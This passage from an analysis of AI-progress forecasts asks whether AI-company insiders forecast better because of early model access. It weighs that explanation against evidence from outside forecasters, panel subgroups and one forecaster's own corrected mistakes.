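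Superforecasters don't always expect slower progress than experts. They gave the same forecast as experts on the Millennium problems and expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than experts did. In the 2022 tournament, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, though that tournament covered many subjects besides AI.

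### Whether insiders' access explains the ranking

Company leaders can use models that nobody outside their companies has seen. This suggests an extended version of the exposure hypothesis, in which insiders know more than subscribers, who know more than people who use free chatbots.

Developers' staff do sometimes benefit from using models before outsiders can. Anyone testing GPT-5.2 at OpenAI before its release would have known that a forecast of 14 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro was far too low for 2026. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, so for a time its staff could use a model that almost no panellist could. But the advantage on a benchmark lasts only until the developer publishes the score, after which an outsider who reads the news can make the same correction.

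Insiders can also tell people what they know. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, and that it would take a year or a year and a half. It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes, which AI solved about 20 months after he spoke, although the solution came from OpenAI. All the panellists could read his statement, but those who gave high forecasts often cited it as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk.

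The panel offers a weak test of whether access matters. If it did, people in the AI industry should have expected more progress than economists, but the two groups' forecasts rarely differed significantly. However, only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and not all of them would have had access to unreleased models. Murphy and colleagues also found that their results barely changed when they raised top-lab staff's share of the expert sample from 8 to 16 percent, but such a small change in weights could hide a real difference. If lab staff forecast 90 percent on some benchmark and everyone else forecast 75, the average would move by only 1.2 points.

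Outsiders who forecast well provide better evidence against the access explanation. The mostly junior respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed gave a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. They expected 60 percent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and AI reached 72.6 percent. *AI 2027*, a scenario written by forecasters outside the AI companies, did about as well as the leaders. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted. These forecasters expected rapid progress and were roughly right without access to secret models.

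The leaders may have predicted well for reasons other than using the models. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to found AI companies, and those who run them have a financial reason to sound optimistic. Both would lead to optimistic predictions, which look good when progress is rapid. Leaders also decide how much to spend on training and know what their customers are ordering, which helps them forecast revenue but has little to do with trying a model.

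Todd's explanation of his own mistakes is also evidence against access as the explanation. He had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected but about a third of the actual result. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like going from 10 to 12. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 without needing a better AI model than the ones he already had, and his forecasts improved.
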